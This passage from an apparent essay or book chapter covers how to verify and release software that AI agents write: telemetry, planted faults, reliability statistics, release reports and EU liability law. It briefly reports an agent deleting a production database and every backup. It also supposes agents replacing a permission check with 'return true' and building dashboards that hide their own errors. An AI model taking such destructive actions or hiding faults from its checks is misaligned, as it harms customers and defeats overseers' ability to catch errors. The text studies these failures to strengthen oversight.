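A security hole can make the telemetry look better. If an agent replaces a permission check with `return true`, requests finish slightly faster and fewer of them end in "access denied". Customers may complain less too. In the telemetry, an intruder reading someone else's documents looks much like an owner reading her own, unless it also records who owns each document.

Quiet data corruption is similar. A refund function that adds the fee instead of subtracting it triggers no error messages or delays. By the time an accountant notices, the wrong amounts may be in the monthly statements and every recent backup. Comparing the service's totals with the bank's each night would expose the mistake much sooner.

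Rollback restores the program, but it doesn't retrieve a payment, an email or a stranger's copy of a medical record. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) mentions an agent that deleted a startup's production database and every volume backup with a single request in April 2026. The deletion took nine seconds, less time than most monitoring systems need to raise an alarm. Protection against such actions has to be in place beforehand. The service can hold large payments for an hour, mark records as deleted but keep them for 30 days, and store backups under an account that no agent can use.

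Some failures are never recorded. If a fault in Leila's app stops it from sending her payment, the server has no request to count as an error, though completed orders per visit will fall. A crash can destroy the log entry that would have described it. If logging stops, the dashboard may show zero errors, so the canary's criteria treat missing telemetry as a failure.

### When agents also build the dashboards

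Agents can write the code that records events, the queries that count them and the alarms that trigger on the counts. If the agent that built the software also writes these, they are open to the same common-mode failures as tests it writes. Suppose the agent wrongly ties payment keys to login sessions, then adds a "Duplicate payments" panel to the dashboard. The panel counts only keys that appear twice within one session, so it shows zero when Leila makes the same payment in two sessions.

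Planted faults can test alarms the way mutation testing tests a test suite. Someone other than the builder creates company-owned accounts and causes known problems at times the builder can't predict. For example, one account might pay for an order twice, another might receive a third account's document, or a server might stop sending logs. The faults have to enter through the running service, because typing a false number into the dashboard would test only the last step. If the alarms catch 17 of 20 planted faults within ten minutes, the detection rate is 85 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 62 to 97 percent. The three misses are more useful than the rate because each one identifies an alarm that needs work.

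Planted faults cover only problems that somebody has thought of, so the team also needs records that the builder didn't produce and can't edit. The bank's statement is one, because it lists both of Leila's payments regardless of what the service recorded about sessions. The router also keeps a record, so if it shows 10,000 requests sent to the canary and the canary logged 9,940, someone should find out what happened to the other 60. If an agent writes the script that compares these records, a person should check its results by hand for a few customers.

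### Turning an incident into a guarantee

The contract for the payment service didn't specify how long the server must keep a key. Suppose the builder chose 24 hours. A customer on a walking holiday presses "Pay" for a £75 order, loses her signal and presses "Try again" 25 hours later. The server no longer has the key, so it charges her a second time. The nightly comparison with the bank finds two payments for one order.

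The team should first save the logs and the database records, refund the customer and search for others who paid twice. It then has to identify the assumption that failed, which is that customers retry within a day. Changing 24 hours to 48 would fix this case and leave the question open. The product manager decides instead that the server must remember keys for 90 days and refuse older ones, which it can recognise because each key includes its creation date. The contract gets a new guarantee, and the builder gets a counterexample:

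```
G23.6      A retry within 90 days creates no second transaction.
           The server refuses any key older than that.

Input      Pay £1 with key K. Wait 25 hours. Pay £1 with key K.
Observed   Two transactions.
Violates   G23.6
```

The verifier first runs this test on the faulty version in simulated time. If the test passes there, it doesn't reproduce the incident. After the repair, the test becomes a regression test, and the verifier writes hidden scenarios with retries after 89 and 91 days. The team should also look up how long real customers wait before retrying and correct the delay in the simulator, which may have been set to a few minutes.

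A guarantee based on Microsoft's outage might require the gateway to keep responding on every type of server in use, at peak load, with Teams traffic added and a seventh of the servers out of service. Requiring these conditions together matters more than the exact number.

### Surveys that link AI code to outages

Several surveys from 2026 suggest that AI-written code already causes incidents at most large companies, but the best-known figures come from companies that sell products to address the problem. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on a survey sponsored by Undo, which sells debugging tools. Of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies, 81 percent said that in the previous six months their organisation had had a production incident or outage linked to its use of AI coding tools. Coleman Parkes carried out the survey,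 according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026).

A figure that high could arise even if AI code were no riskier than other code. Suppose a company has ten incidents in six months and AI tools contribute to 20 percent of its changes. If those changes are exactly as risky as the rest, the chance that at least one incident involves AI is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 percent. If they are half as risky, the chance is still about 69 percent. "Linked to" could also cover an incident in which an engineer used an AI tool on code unrelated to the failure.

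By coincidence, 89 percent is also the headline figure in Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident*. Censuswide surveyed 500 American engineers and engineering leaders in March 2026 for Qodo, which sells AI code review. According to CoderLegion's *Developers Trust AI Code. They Also Don't Trust It. Both Are True*, the most common kind of incident was a security vulnerability, at 53 percent, which may never have interrupted anything. Qodo's more relevant figure is that one organisation in four had suffered a complete outage "directly caused by AI-generated code". But that figure relies on respondents' beliefs about the cause, which can be disputed. Qodo points to outages at Amazon linked in part to AI-assisted changes, while Woodruff notes that Amazon denied that AI-written code had caused any of its March retail outages.

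The answer options also make a large difference. *State of AI in Security & Development* (2026), by the security company Aikido, asked 450 people about vulnerabilities from AI-generated code. Twenty percent reported a serious incident, 49 percent reported a minor issue, 20 percent were not aware of any and 11 percent answered no. A headline could give 20 percent by counting only serious incidents, or 69 percent by including minor issues. New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026) has a summary headed "78% more incidents", but the text beneath it indicates that 78 percent of respondents report more incidents, without giving the size of the increase. New Relic sells tools for monitoring software, and 96 percent of the respondents consider such tools important for managing AI-generated code.

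These surveys would be easier to judge if their full questionnaires were published with the headlines. DORA, a research programme at Google, does publish its *Survey Questions*. Woodruff cites its 2025 finding that AI adoption went with faster delivery but less stable releases. He also cites a Faros AI analysis of about 22,000 developers, in which production incidents per pull request rose by 242.7 percent on teams that used AI heavily. A rate like this is much more informative than the share of companies with at least one incident. It still doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because agents' pull requests are often larger and teams that adopt AI heavily may differ in other ways. Woodruff thinks the risk is growing, but concedes that nobody has traced any of the November 2026 outages to AI-written code.

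A team can collect better evidence about its own software by recording which change caused each incident, who or what wrote that change, and whether a person read it. It also needs the total number of changes of each kind to compare incident rates. Suppose agents wrote 9,000 changes that led to six incidents, and people wrote 1,000 that led to two. Agents' code would account for three quarters of the incidents but have a third of the incident rate of people's code. With only eight incidents, that difference could be due to chance.

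## Deciding how much evidence is enough to release

Suppose someone has to decide whether to release version 413 of the payment service, which has passed 3,000 fresh scenarios without a failure. That result doesn't rule out 1,000 failures a day once the service is released.

### What a clean record shows

Let *p* be the chance that a single run fails. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* of them all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent limit is the failure rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

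(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*. For 3,000 clean runs the limit is 0.1 percent, which at a million requests a day means up to 1,000 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but these runs can't show it. The same formula gives the earlier limit of 1.5 percent for 200 clean scenarios.

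To lower the limit to one failure a day, the team needs 3 million clean runs. At 3,000 runs an hour, that takes about six weeks.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that someone who knows only how long a program has run without failure should give it even odds of running that long again without one. By that rule, version 413 has an even chance of failing within the next 3,000 requests, which the service receives in a little over four minutes.

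A team can gather enough evidence sooner by testing the dangerous operation directly. Suppose retries make up 1 percent of requests, or 10,000 a day, and only a retry can charge a customer twice. Then 30,000 test retries without a double charge are enough to support an upper limit of one double charge a day, and running them takes ten hours instead of six weeks.

### How the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that every run adds new information, but repeats of one scenario add little. If the 3,000 runs are 60 scenarios run 50 times each, the limit could be as high as 5 percent.

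The runs also have to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. Scenarios that an agent writes from a specification rest on guesses about how customers behave, so even a million of them may not include, for example, a retry after 25 hours.

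A clean record means less if the checks miss failures, as LLM judges often do. If they miss half, the limit doubles to 2,000 failures a day. No number of runs will expose a misreading that the builder and the checks share. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt had moved to whether the test equipment and the oracle could be trusted.

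Agents also make it easy to write another version when one fails its tests. Suppose ten successive versions each fail on 0.1 percent of requests. Any one of them has a 5 percent chance of passing 3,000 fresh runs, so there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will. A team that releases the first clean version and ignores the earlier failures will greatly overestimate the strength of its evidence.

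The worst problem is that the program keeps changing. Littlewood and Strigini call the possible harm from a bad fix "unbounded", because one wrong line can turn a service that fails once a year into one that fails on every request. Testing can restore confidence only by running the new version for a long time. A six-week test was conceivable when a program changed twice a year, but a team that merges 1,000 changes a week would merge 6,000 more before the test ended.

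A team that releases daily and runs 3,000 scenarios an hour can rerun 72,000 scenarios on each version. On that evidence alone, it can't show that the failure rate is below one in 24,000 requests, however many years the service has run well. The old record still counts for something, but only if the team can show that a change doesn't affect a guarantee.

### One failure in a billion hours

Some software has to be far more reliable than a payment service. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. That sounds extravagant, but for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft it still leaves about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. By the zero-failure formula, a test would need:

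3 / 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion failure-free hours ≈ 342,000 years

Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten this to 34 years. At NASA, Butler and Finelli (1993) worked through a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. At that rate, a single failure would take 1.14 million years on average to occur.

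Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement doesn't avoid impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program that failed on 98 percent of inputs after its first fix and on 0.08 percent after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command-and-control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so later fixes remove faults that rarely had any effect.

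Voting among several versions doesn't avoid the problem, because the team would have to show that the versions rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli note that if the versions fail together once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably not reveal a joint failure.

One exception is a system that receives one input a day but that a tester can run ten times a second. By Butler and Finelli's figures, about 16 months of testing could show that it meets the target. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all. Littlewood and Strigini objected in 2011 to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit for all software. How much reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available about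 it.

### What other evidence can add

Engineers may have evidence about a program beyond its test results, such as a proof, a simple design or a long run of earlier successes. Littlewood and Strigini accept that all of these can add confidence, but they doubt that they add much.

If a team's last 20 services all met their reliability targets and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one does too is (20 + 1) / (20 + 2), or about 95 percent. Even this assumes that the new service resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to measure such resemblance. The assumption is especially weak for a team that switched to a new coding model last month. Starting with a stronger belief doesn't help much either. An engineer who concludes after 1,000 hours of testing that a program will probably run for a million hours must have believed nearly that much beforehand.

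Proof looks more promising now than it did in 1993, when Littlewood and Strigini thought it might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed. Claude's proofs for 123 libraries suggest that some now do, at least for properties such as memory safety. Their other objection still stands, because a proof covers a description of the program and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones.

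A 2011 proposal treats proof as evidence that a program has no faults at all. Suppose the team is 99 percent sure that its proof rules out double charges in the live system, and that if the proof is wrong, at most one request in 1,000 charges twice. The chance of a double charge on any request is then at most 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is 100 times lower than without the proof.

That calculation depends heavily on the 99 percent, which should come from records of how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting such records. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, remarked that expensive analyses showing accidents to be sufficiently improbable "are so often wrong", so a team has some reason to doubt its confidence in its own proof too.

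Simple design may be the most useful addition for a team with agents. The payment team could put a small guard between the service and the bank that refuses a second payment for the same order, whatever the rest of the code does. A person can read the guard, and an agent can prove its main property. Because the guard rarely changes, its clean record remains useful evidence while agents rewrite the code around it. On a related principle, British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s never credited safety-critical software with better than one failure in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

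### The release report

All this evidence has to reach the person who decides. Sion and April propose a report that gives each requirement a status, the evidence for it and whatever the verifier could not check. For version 413, part of it might look like this:

| Guarantee | Status | Evidence | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key creates one transaction | Verified | 30,000 clean retries; tests caught all 24 planted faults | One server, imitation bank |
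| The same, after a new login | Verified | 6,000 clean retries with a login in between | Phone app only |
| A retry returns the first receipt | Violated | A retry after midnight returns a new receipt number | Retries that cross midnight |
| One key creates one transaction when two servers receive it at once | Untested | None | No test environment with two servers |

"Verified" means only that the software passed the checks in the contract, within the scope in the last column. To assemble the report, the team should:

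1. Copy the guarantees from the Verification Contract, not from the test results, so that a guarantee nobody tested still gets a row.
2. Count only evidence from this exact version. If a check last ran on version 412, its guarantee is untested until the check runs again.
3. Give the number of independent runs behind each claim, and list the earlier candidates that failed.
4. List the failures that the builder disputes, since one false oracle can block a correct program.
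5. Compare the results with limits that people approved in advance, and make a recommendation.

A person then decides whether the evidence is enough to release. Sion and April leave out an overall trust score because nobody has an empirical basis for combining such different kinds of evidence. Half of the rows above are verified, but a score of 50 percent would not show whether the unverified half risks a wrong receipt number or a stolen account.

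For version 413, managers should worry more about the untested row than the violated one. Customer service can explain a wrong receipt number, but two servers that receive the same retry at once could charge a customer twice. Instead of building a bigger test environment first, the team could send all of a customer's requests to the same server, which would keep the release within tested conditions.

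Sion and April acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether people make better release decisions with such a report than with ordinary test results.

### A dashboard, a payment service and an infusion pump

Sion and April's rule that evidence should scale with the possible harm comes from DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software. It demands more verification and more independence as the software's level rises, and the level depends on how badly a failure could affect the flight. The three kinds of independence in the table come from IEEE 1012, a standard for verification. DO-178C doesn't apply to any of the products below, and a medical device has regulations of its own, but the same reasoning works for all three:

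| | Internal dashboard | Payment service | Infusion pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst likely failure | A manager sees the wrong sales figures | Customers pay twice | A patient receives a fatal dose |
| Can the company undo it? | Yes | Mostly, with refunds | No |
| Technical independence | The builder's own tests, if they catch planted faults | A verifier in a fresh session | A separate team with its own methods |
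| Managerial independence | None | The builder can't start, configure or stop the verifier | The verifiers report to different managers |
| Financial independence | None | Nothing rewards the verifier for a pass | The verifiers have their own budget |
| An untested guarantee | Note it and release | Block the release if money or access is at stake | Block the release |

If people open the dashboard 100 times a day, 300 clean runs put the upper bound on errors at about one a day. That is probably good enough for sales figures that someone will compare with the accounts anyway. The payment service needs the 30,000 clean retries, the small guard and a nightly comparison with the bank. A named manager should approve each remaining risk.

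Testing alone can't practically provide enough evidence to release the pump. Ten thousand pumps in constant use run for 87.6 million hours a year. To show that together they would cause fewer than one fatal error a year, the manufacturer would need about 263 million failure-free hours, or 30,000 years on one pump. A separate mechanical limit on the flow would reduce what the software has to guarantee. Agents could still write the code that calculates the dose, but it should be short enough for people to read, and on present evidence people should read it.

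Following a standard doesn't establish a failure rate either. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its top safety level but notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that users of the standard still disagreed about what they could claim from following it.

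### Who answers for code that nobody read?

Stanford Law School's essay argues that software should be "traceable to an appropriate responsible party", and that StrongDM's method makes this difficult. The essay's example is a subtle error in unread code that lets an intruder in, which could be blamed on the three engineers, the AI model's provider or the company that sold the product. It also points out that sellers still use the same "as is" disclaimers as when people reviewed the code, and that customers have no standard for judging whether a satisfaction score is high enough.

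The essay overstates its case a little when it claims that no human wrote the tests, because it also describes people designing the specifications and curating the scenarios. A company can record those people's decisions. A release report that listed who approved the contract, which model built each version and who authorised the release would restore much of the missing record of responsibility. The company would still lack an engineer who understands the code, which is the essay's deeper concern.

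European law is clearer about who pays. Under the revised Product Liability Directive (Council of the European Union), software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and its developer counts as the manufacturer. Liability doesn't depend on fault. A company whose defective software injures someone has to pay even if it tested carefully, and whether anyone read the code doesn't affect the basic claim. The provider of a coding model probably isn't liable merely because its model wrote the program, since the directive covers makers of components that are part of the product or connect to it.

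The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Member states have until that day to adopt them into national law. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Germany published its act in October, while Austria's parliament still had no government bill on 4 December.

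An injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That would be very hard with a million lines of code that even the manufacturer has never read, so the directive helps in several ways:

- Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that damage.
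- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or the causal link is likely.

The company can rebut each presumption, and a good release report would help it do so. But the report could also hurt the company, for instance if a manager signed it while it listed the fatal case as "untested". Keeping no records is hardly safer, because of the third rule.

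Manufacturers have a defence if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The test is objective, so a company would probably struggle to use it for a fault that an ordinary reviewer could have seen in the code. A company that controls its software's updates also cannot escape liability by showing that a later update introduced the defect, which matters a great deal for a team that releases every day.

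The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes purely financial loss, property used only for professional purposes, and data used even partly for those purposes. A patient with a faulty pump would have a claim, but Leila would have none under these rules if the payment service charged her bakery twice. She would have to rely on other law or on her contract with the service, and the contract may well contain the old disclaimer.
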